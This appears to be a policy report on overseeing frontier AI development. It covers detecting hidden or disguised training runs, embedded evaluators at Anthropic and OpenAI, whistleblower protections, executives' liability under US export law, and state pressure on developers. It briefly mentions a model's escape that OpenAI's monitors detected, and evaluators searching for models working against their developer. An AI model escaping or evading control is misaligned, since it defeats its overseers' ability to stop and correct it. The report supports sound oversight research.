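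Combining a day's recordings works better. This method still caught at least 87% of runs under the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. If the 29-day run needed that much more compute, it would last 56 to 107 days, giving officials more time to find it.

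These results come from simulated power data, and data from a real data centre may be noisier. The method detects training by the rhythm of its power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger a false alarm.

Measurements closer to the chip give more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports separating training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring a chip's power from outside. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own counters, which record data such as power and memory use. They collected 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. As Kimpson and colleagues summarise, their method was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. An inspector using these counters also has to trust that the operator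 hasn't altered them.

Another approach is to have the developer prove what it trained. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that wraps each training step and sends proof of it to a verifier while the run continues. Officials could follow a declared run this way, but they would learn nothing about any run the developer didn't declare.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable leaving a cluster. The taps would store a digital fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. This might deter a developer from hiding a run, but the audit could easily come too late to stop it.

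The most direct proposals let an authority stop the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its certificate. With weekly renewal, the paper's example cluster could do at most 2.4 × 10^25 more operations after the regulator refused to renew.

| Method | What exists | What an inspector must rely on |
|---|---|---|
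| Power meter for a whole data centre | Tests on simulated data | The meter |
| Power probe at the chip | Tests on real hardware | Access to the servers |
| The chip's own counters | Tests on real workloads | The operator's hardware and software |
| Proof of each training step | Working software | The developer's use of it |
| Taps on all data cables | A design and a cost estimate | Taps on every cable |
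| Approval by several parties before a run starts | No prototype | Special hardware and an agreed set of approvers |

Some of the working methods could help with a training run this year. Building a requirement for an authority's approval into the chips would take much longer, because developers already own large numbers of chips without this feature.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a developer can see a training run in progress. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator,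 but the dates support its argument.

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction.

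Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture are also working together, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

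OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced four evaluators. Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developer. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models in training. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, less than half the length of a 90-day run, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

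The evaluators at OpenAI work under tighter rules than METR does at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

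Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right that it falls short, since few employees need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Still, METR could learn more about a frontier training run at either company than any US official is entitled to know.

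METR can warn the company and, later, the public, but it can't stop a run. Even under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator would have 72 hours to warn Commerce, and the example cluster could do another 10^25 operations in that time.

### Employees who report

An employee may know things that no meter can detect, such as a plan to skip a safety test, but could lose their job for disclosing them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if he is wrong about why he was dismissed, employees who believe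 him will probably tell evaluators less.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But if only five people knew about a training run, the developer may soon work out which of them reported it.

A federal bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records no House action since then. Whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The bill offers nothing to an engineer who reports a dangerous training run on legally bought chips.

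### Runs that are hard to see

Developers can divide a run among several sites, each of which looks modest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods of distributed training could make small clusters useful when combined. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that officials could still detect such a run if they could identify training at each site. That would require information from every provider involved, perhaps in several countries.

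Short training runs leave less time to detect and stop them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. But a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably in a shorter run after the main training, and the example cluster would finish a run of 10^25 operations in three days. Such runs may also look different from the main training, because a cluster doing reinforcement learning may spend much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves users.

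The total number of operations may also be the wrong thing to monitor. OpenAI's own monitors detected the escape of 20 September because they were tracking what the model did. A power meter or a quarterly report would not have revealed it.

Mixed use is probably the most common difficulty, because developers move chips between training and serving users. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main job had 90% of the peak power for AI work. If half the chips were answering users' questions, the rhythm of training would be fainter. Officials who suspected a forbidden run in such a cluster would need the operator's help to stop only the training. Cutting the power without that help would also cut off every hospital and business using the cluster's models.

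## Holding executives and researchers personally liable

Officials who learn of a training run after it has finished can still punish the people who approved it, and the prospect of punishment may influence later decisions. US export law already allows long prison sentences. But as of December 2026, prosecutors were not known to have charged anyone for deciding to train or release a model. The defendants in AI cases so far are accused of moving chips.

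### Crimes, civil fines and denial orders

ECRA's penalties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, depend on the defendant's state of mind. A person who wilfully breaks the Act, the EAR or a licence commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about an unlicensed gun dealer, the Supreme Court held that to act wilfully, a person must generally know that the conduct is unlawful but need not know which law forbids it. Courts have applied much the same test to exports. An exporter who hides a shipment from customs probably meets the test even without having read the EAR, but one who honestly and wrongly believes that no licence is needed does not.

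The Commerce Department can impose a civil fine without proving wilfulness and, for most violations, without proving that the person knew a licence was necessary. A federal appeals court accepted such strict liability under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum fine for each violation is $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The dollar figure did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget director told agencies to skip that year's inflation adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). For the 27 servers in the Lui case, which cost about $7.6 million, the maximum civil fine would be about $15.2 million.

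BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a named person from taking part in exports. According to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the order can serve as a punishment or prevent a violation. It can end a trader's career, but its standard terms concern items exported or about to be exported from the United States, so an American executive under a denial order could probably still approve a training run in Texas.

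Commerce can bar a convicted offender from exporting for up to 10 years. After notice and a chance for a hearing, it can extend the bar to anyone connected with the offender through ownership, control or a "position of responsibility". If a developer pleaded guilty to an export crime, its chief executive could therefore lose the right to export without a finding that the executive knew about the crime.

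### Approving a breach and using smuggled chips

ECRA applies to people besides the exporter, because it forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a violation. An executive who approves an illegal sale can be liable even if a subordinate ships the goods. A criminal case requires proof that the executive acted wilfully, but a civil case may not require it, because the words "permit, or approve" don't mention wilfulness.

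ECRA also forbids anyone to buy, finance, store or use an item covered by the EAR if they know of a violation connected with it. This provision comes closest to making it an offence to decide to train a model. An executive who orders a training run on servers she knows were smuggled into China breaks the law herself, even if she never exported anything. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break the equivalent rule in the EAR, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of US controls.

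The offence depends on where the chips came from, so an executive could train the same model on licensed chips without committing it.

A convicted person also forfeits property used in the crime or obtained through it. A prosecutor could argue that this includes the weights of a model trained on smuggled chips. The argument is untested, and the company that owns the weights would have to be convicted, not just an employee. If the argument succeeded, it would fix a weakness in the chip controls, which is that a developer can lose its servers but keep the model.

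### The rule on work by US persons

Section 744.6 of the EAR regulates what "US persons" do, even when no controlled item moves. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires U.S. persons to have a licence to "support" certain foreign work on nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, or to support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such work.

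A researcher in San Francisco who agrees to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit needs a licence, even if the chips and weights stay in Texas, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The rule can therefore stop a particular training run, but only because of who the client is, so she can still train an equally dangerous model for her own employer.

It is less clear whether the rule could apply to a public release. A chief executive might publish a model's weights even though the developer's tests show that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Read literally, "may assist" is a low standard, and the rule expressly excludes published software from its provisions on chip making but not from its provisions on weapons. But a conviction would be unlikely, because a prosecutor would probably have to connect the release to an actual weapons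 programme, not just to the possibility that one might download the model. The chief executive could also raise the free-speech arguments from the encryption cases.

BIS added the provisions on chip making in October 2022 to keep American expertise out of advanced chip factories in China. They apply to equipment that the EAR would not otherwise cover, such as some foreign-made machines. A US person needs a licence to deliver this equipment to such a factory, service it there or authorise its shipment. BIS exempts people who carry out someone else's decision to approve a shipment, such as by doing clerical work.

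This unusual exemption protects the clerk who books the freight but leaves the manager who approved the shipment liable. A law on training runs could likewise place a duty on whoever authorises the run and exempt the engineers who carry it out.

The chip-making provisions, however, exempt people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a listed friendly country, such as Japan or the Netherlands, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns most of their employer. In practice, the provisions mainly restrict Americans who work for Chinese companies.

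### The AI chip cases

Federal prosecutors charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, according to the Department of Justice. The table shows the roles of 13 people in five American cases. Its entries are allegations, except for the two guilty pleas.

| Role | Defendant | Alleged or admitted conduct | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder of a server maker | Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw of Super Micro | Conspiring to divert servers to China | Charged March 2026; pleaded not guilty |
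| Associate of the same company | Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | The same conspiracy | Charged March 2026; then a fugitive |
| Contractor linked to the same company | Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | The same conspiracy | Pleaded guilty October 2026 |
| Owner of a computer firm | Greg Lui | Smuggling more than $300 million of servers | Arrested October 2026 |
| Owners of a trading firm | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions | Exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Charged 2025 |
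| Owner of a Texas trading firm | The head of Hao Global | Smuggling H100s and H200s | Pleaded guilty October 2025 |
| Chief executive of an IT services firm, and owner of a technology firm | Two men in a related case | Helping to get chips to China | Charged December 2025 |
| Buyers and a supplier | Four people in a Florida case | Exporting chips through a front company | Charged November 2025 |

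Prosecutors in Taiwan have separately indicted nine people in AI chip cases under Taiwan's own laws.

The Super Micro case is the largest. The indictment describes a scheme that began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion of technology, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents and a pass-through company. They also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice, but his plea doesn't establish that Liaw is guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating.

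The FBI alleges that the Chinese government bought the servers in the Lui case, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege in the indictment, cited by the Los Angeles Times, that Lui's firm received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipment companies in 2024. Lui also faces charges of smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

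Liaw was probably the most powerful of these defendants, because he co-founded a large supplier of AI servers. But his case concerns an alleged decision to sell servers. The investigation of Phil Zimmermann over his encryption program is a closer precedent for a decision to release model weights, and it ended without charges.

### Why a chief executive is harder to convict

A trader who writes "Malaysia" on a form while arranging delivery to China creates evidence of both the breach and its wilfulness. The false statement is also a separate violation. Dummy servers would be even stronger evidence of wilfulness, because setting up fake equipment for inspectors has to be deliberate.

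A chief executive rarely fills in such forms. The sales team finds the customer, the compliance department checks it, a lawyer advises on the licence, and the chief executive approves a budget or a summary. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors must prove what that person knew, and the job title isn't enough to prove it. Convicting the company is easier because courts attribute employees' acts to it, and some courts will also add together what several employees knew, which prosecutors can't do in a case against an individual.

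Legal advice makes the difference larger. Someone who gives a lawyer all the facts and honestly follows the advice has a good argument that any breach wasn't wilful. A large developer can get an opinion on every doubtful contract, while a small trader may never consult a lawyer.

An executive can't escape liability by refusing to learn the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and that carelessness isn't enough.

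The phrase came up again in December 2026. After a closed hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Brian Mast accused him of "wilful blindness" toward national security concerns about the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. This was a politician's criticism, not a legal finding. Prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and Huang was not a target of their investigations. He told lawmakers that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

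His statement concerns what Nvidia believed, which a prosecutor would also have to investigate. General warnings that smugglers wanted Nvidia's chips would not prove that a chief executive knew about a particular illegal sale, but an email telling staff not to visit a suspicious customer's warehouse might.

### What the Park doctrine would add

US courts sometimes convict executives without proof that they knew of a breach. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the company had not solved the problem when they returned. A jury convicted Park under federal food law, although he had delegated sanitation to others. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975.

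Under *United States v. Park*, a responsible corporate officer is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Park was fined $250, but later defendants have gone to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives whose eggs gave people salmonella.

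Judges couldn't simply apply this doctrine to ECRA's criminal penalties, because Congress wrote "willfully" into the statute. Congress would have to create a lesser offence without that requirement. For example, it could punish an officer who had the authority to stop an unlicensed training run but let it continue. A prosecutor could then rely on the company's organisation chart and computing records instead of searching for an incriminating email, and the officer couldn't escape liability by avoiding bad news.

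The doctrine would not make a dangerous training run illegal, however. Park was guilty because food law already prohibited the conditions in the warehouse. Federal law currently has no comparable prohibition on training a dangerous model, so the responsible officer would have no violation to prevent.

Fairness also limits how severely the law can punish someone who didn't know about an offence. The food law's basic offence carries at most a year in prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow up to 20 years, but it would require recklessness, a standard between Park's and ECRA's.

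### Roth, ZTE and Meng

J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project, and he carried some project data on a trip to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him of illegally exporting military technology and related crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

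The university's export control officer had warned Roth, which helped prosecutors prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful. In 2011 an appeals court upheld his conviction and held that prosecutors did not also have to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

Roth's case shows that a researcher can go to prison for sharing access within a laboratory, even without selling anything. In June 2026, between Lutnick's first and second letters, an Anthropic manager who knowingly let a foreign engineer keep working on Mythos 5 without a licence would have similarly risked prosecution. But Roth's case involved arms controls and a list that clearly covered military data, while the Anthropic manager could have disputed whether the letter was lawful.

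ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping US goods to Iran. In April 2018, after finding that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, BIS issued a denial order that cut off its supply of American components. ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased. To get the order lifted, it agreed in June to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its board and senior leadership within 30 days and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS for 10 years.

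ZTE's leaders lost their jobs without prosecutors having to prove what each of them had known. This is a powerful way to influence decision-makers, but BIS could use it only because ZTE couldn't operate without American parts. A Chinese developer that already has its chips can hold out longer. An American developer depends on the government in other ways. For example, the Defense Department can suspend a contractor over export violations, as BIS notes in its list of sanctions. Even if a company replaced its leaders, the new ones could approve the same kind of training run unless a settlement forbade it.

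Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States. US prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. She spent almost three years on bail there, fighting extradition. In September 2021 she agreed to a statement of facts without pleading guilty and went home. A US court dismissed the charges in December 2022.

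Her arrest shows that senior executives of foreign companies can be arrested when they travel. The charge was fraud, however, and prosecutors had a presentation that Meng had given to the bank. They would have no comparable evidence against a Chinese executive who approved a training run in China and said nothing to an American institution. The arrest also had serious consequences. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days after Meng's arrest and released them on the day she left Canada.

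### An executive approves a run on rented chips

Suppose an American developer rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. In March 2027 the developer's chief executive approves a 90-day run to train a commercial model for a Chinese internet company. Nobody applies for a licence. At 40% utilisation the run takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

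To convict the chief executive under ECRA and the November rule, a prosecutor would have to prove all of the following:

1. The rule covers the chips. This is easy for H100s.
2. The client or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Company records should settle it, unless the ownership is disguised.
3. The data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to or for Chinese companies. The 2,000 chips have about 31.7 million.
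4. A transfer took place, although the chips stayed where they were. The defence would dispute BIS's authority to call this a transfer.
5. The transfer needed a licence, and nobody had one.
6. The chief executive caused, aided or approved the transfer, and didn't merely approve a project whose location others chose.
7. The chief executive knew who the client was and roughly how much computing power it would get.
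8. The chief executive acted wilfully, which means knowing that the arrangement was unlawful.

The first three could be simple. The fourth is a legal question that might end the case before trial. The last three depend on the chief executive's own messages and on witnesses.

If the general counsel had written "we need a licence for this" and the chief executive had replied "put the Dutch subsidiary on the contract", the prosecutor would have a strong case and could add a charge of evasion. If the general counsel had advised that only the data centre needed to worry about licences, a conviction would be unlikely, though BIS might still seek a civil fine. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs about $8.6 million, so the maximum fine would be about twice that, or $17.3 million. BIS might argue for a larger figure based on the value of the chips.

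Small changes to the facts would remove the offence. With 750 chips and no other Chinese customers at the data centre, the computing power would be below the limit. The rule wouldn't apply if the client were French or the chips were in Texas. If the chips were in Texas but the client were Chinese military intelligence, the chief executive would need a licence under the US-persons rule instead, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that any chip had moved. The prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the model was dangerous in any of these cases.

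### Deterrence, talent and openness

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Controls on smuggling may therefore fail to deter a trader who sees large profits and few arrests. Rules on frontier developers should work better, because there are few developers, officials know who runs them, and a chief executive has a career and a fortune to lose.

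The 2022 rule on US persons is good evidence that personal liability can change behaviour quickly. Within days, and before anyone had gone to prison, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC reportedly asked American employees in important jobs to leave. But some people respond by changing their legal status instead of their work. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, later gave up his US citizenship.

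American developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, so a harsh rule could drive away people they need. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to charges against several academics, gives some idea of the risk. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities near the end of the programme, and about 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who felt unsafe did not necessarily leave. Still, prosecutors had charged only a tiny fraction of these researchers, which suggests the fear spread far beyond those under investigation.

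Fear could also make developers less open about safety. ECRA's wilfulness requirement already gives executives a reason to dislike written warnings, because a warning can become evidence that they acted wilfully. If researchers faced prison as well, they might stop recording doubts about a model or talking to outside evaluators. Responsible people in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and medicine, do write safety reports while facing personal liability, but those industries have settled rules about what counts as safe, and frontier AI doesn't.

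To encourage openness, BIS treats voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason to reduce the civil penalty. The company has up to 180 days after its first notice to submit the full account, which is long enough for two 90-day training runs. A researcher can report a violation independently, but the company gets credit only if senior management authorised the disclosure. Disclosure doesn't prevent a criminal referral, so an executive who approved the violation may see confessing to BIS as worse than keeping quiet.

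The best compromise is probably to put liability on the few people who authorise very large runs or releases and to exempt the researchers who carry them out. Researchers would still be liable for lying to officials or hiding a run. The law should also protect anyone who reports a problem promptly, including an executive. This arrangement would preserve much of the deterrence while threatening far fewer people, though it would do little about a researcher who secretly copies the weights.

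### What BIS can afford to enforce

BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. Its current funding is about a twentieth of the value of the technology in the Super Micro case. The Justice Department and the FBI pay for much of the work on criminal cases, so BIS's budget understates total government spending on enforcement.

At the July hearing, Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. The question was reasonable, because BIS had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, and adding one costs far less than a criminal investigation. BIS listed Megaspeed in November, after the hearing.

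The Department of Justice credits the Commerce Department with an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across export cases compared with the Biden administration. A few large settlements can produce such an increase, so it doesn't show that the risk of getting caught has risen nearly as much.

More agents would help BIS check warehouses, trace shell companies and interview data-centre operators. They would make less difference to frontier developers in the United States, which break no export rule by training models domestically on their own chips.

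### The four questions for personal liability

Export law can put a duty on any individual who takes part in a violation, including the executive who approves it and the researcher who shares controlled data. Whether there is a violation depends on the client, the destination, the origin of the chips or the recipient of the data. An executive who trains a model domestically for the company's own use usually has no such duty.

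An executive who fears prosecution can often choose a lawful client or location for the same run. An executive who delegates approval to a subordinate to evade the law commits another violation. The US-persons rule bans Americans from helping Chinese military intelligence even if they move abroad, but a foreign colleague outside the United States isn't a US person and can do the work instead.

Prosecutors usually act late. In the Super Micro case, they filed charges about 29 months after the alleged scheme began, long enough for nine consecutive 90-day training runs. BIS can act sooner by issuing a temporary denial order if it learns that a violation is imminent, but the order stops only exports, not computation.

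Penalties for individuals can be severe, although judges rarely impose the maximum. Roth's four years in prison were a fifth of the 20 years that ECRA now allows for a single wilful violation.

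## Developers protected or employed by a government

US prosecutors have little power over a chief executive who lives and works in Hangzhou. The United States can restrict the company's suppliers, freeze the executive's assets or wait for the executive to travel. The executive's own government can do much more. A government can also exempt a developer from ordinary rules, especially one who works for its military.

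### What the United States can do to a Chinese developer

BIS has put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. In October 2019 it listed SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, for research that helped modernise the Chinese military. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, partly for developing large AI models for defence. A developer's choice of what to train can therefore lead to a listing, although a listing only restricts what others may supply to the developer.

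Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year after BIS listed it, and its GLM-5.3 was among the leading open-weight models of 2026. The listing did not persuade the company's leaders to stop training or publishing models. It may have slowed Zhipu down, but nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was not on the list before October 2025, and BIS added no company between then and July 2026, so DeepSeek was still free of these restrictions in July.

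The US Treasury can sanction people as well as companies. When it puts someone on its main sanctions list, it freezes their property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with them. Banks in other countries often refuse to serve them too. After the Treasury sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in 2020, she said she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home.

The Treasury is not known to have done this to the head of a leading AI developer. It used a milder measure against SenseTime in December 2021, barring Americans from investing in the company just before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but completed it that month.

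The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, enacted in January 2023, also lets the president sanction the chief executive and directors of a foreign company that knowingly steals important American trade secrets. A president would struggle to argue that large-scale distillation of a closed American model is such theft, because the distiller collects only answers that the developer sells to its customers.

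An arrest abroad, like Meng Wanzhou's in Vancouver, requires a charge that US prosecutors can prove and a country willing to hand over the suspect. No leader of an AI developer is publicly known to have been arrested this way. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who secretly founded an AI company in China, is only a partial exception, because he lived in the United States and his crime was theft. US agents arrested him in California in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing Google's trade secrets about AI supercomputers.

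The risk of arrest abroad may keep Chinese founders in China. They could lose investors, recruits and conference invitations as a result, but they don't need to leave the country to train a model.

### What Beijing can do to its own developers

Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country, without a foreign court's help, if they decide that the departure might harm national security or interests.

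In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some researchers' passports to restrict their travel. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They make it plausible that DeepSeek's staff faced pressure not to travel, but they don't establish that the government had formally banned them from leaving China.

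The evidence is stronger for Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, laying off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. After the meeting, officials told them not to leave the country, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*, which relies on the Financial Times. They could still travel within China, and officials had not charged them.

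Beijing then blocked the purchase on national security grounds. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that Meta was preparing in August to undo the whole deal. Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase.

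Meta, an American company, had paid for Manus and owned it through Singapore, but Beijing could still reverse the sale. The founders' presence in China must have helped Beijing, although Meta had its own reasons to avoid a fight with the Chinese government. The case is weaker evidence about control over training, because Manus relied largely on other companies' models.

China's Commerce Ministry also reviewed the sale, partly under its export controls. Chinese regulations treat sending technology abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation as an export. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

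It is less clear how the catalogue applies to a general language model. In practice, Beijing has let Chinese developers publish weights that anyone abroad can download, but has stopped Meta from buying a company that makes an app. This makes some sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep talented people and successful companies in China, but much less sense as a way to stop dangerous models from spreading.

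The Chinese government also controls some releases at home. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rule exempts models that a developer uses only for its own research. It may therefore require a Chinese executive to get permission to launch a chatbot, but not to train the model behind it.

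The Chinese government could easily use these powers to pressure an executive into cancelling a training run, but there is little public evidence that it has done so out of concern that a model might be dangerous.

### Exemptions for military work

Developers that work for a military can fall outside rules that apply to everyone else. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The Act doesn't apply to a targeting system that a company builds for a European army and sells to nobody else, but if the company also sells it to a private security firm, the Act applies to the civilian use. The exclusion covers systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer that sells its model on the European market must still follow the rules for models even if an army is one of its customers.

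California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract could therefore prevent a developer from publishing a report that state law would otherwise require, for example because the model's abilities are classified.

US export rules have little effect on developers' work for the US government, because handing model weights to the Pentagon in Virginia is not an export. If a US agency sends controlled items abroad for its own official use, a licence exception often covers the shipment.

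The government has strong reasons to want powerful models. On 1 December 2026, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* reported that Anthropic was offering its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in four months. Anthropic did not publish how many were serious or how many the participants had fixed, so the total may exaggerate the benefit. Still, officials who receive such results will probably be reluctant to stop the developer from training a better model.

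### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can press a developer to supply a model or to withhold one. The Trump administration did both to Anthropic within four months in 2026. Its June export order came after a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

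On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

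Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel supply, and it is unclear whether he could have. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require companies to accept certain orders and give them priority. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have cited both grounds to reject an order for an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that the law would be useless in an emergency if suppliers could use their own terms of service to refuse orders.

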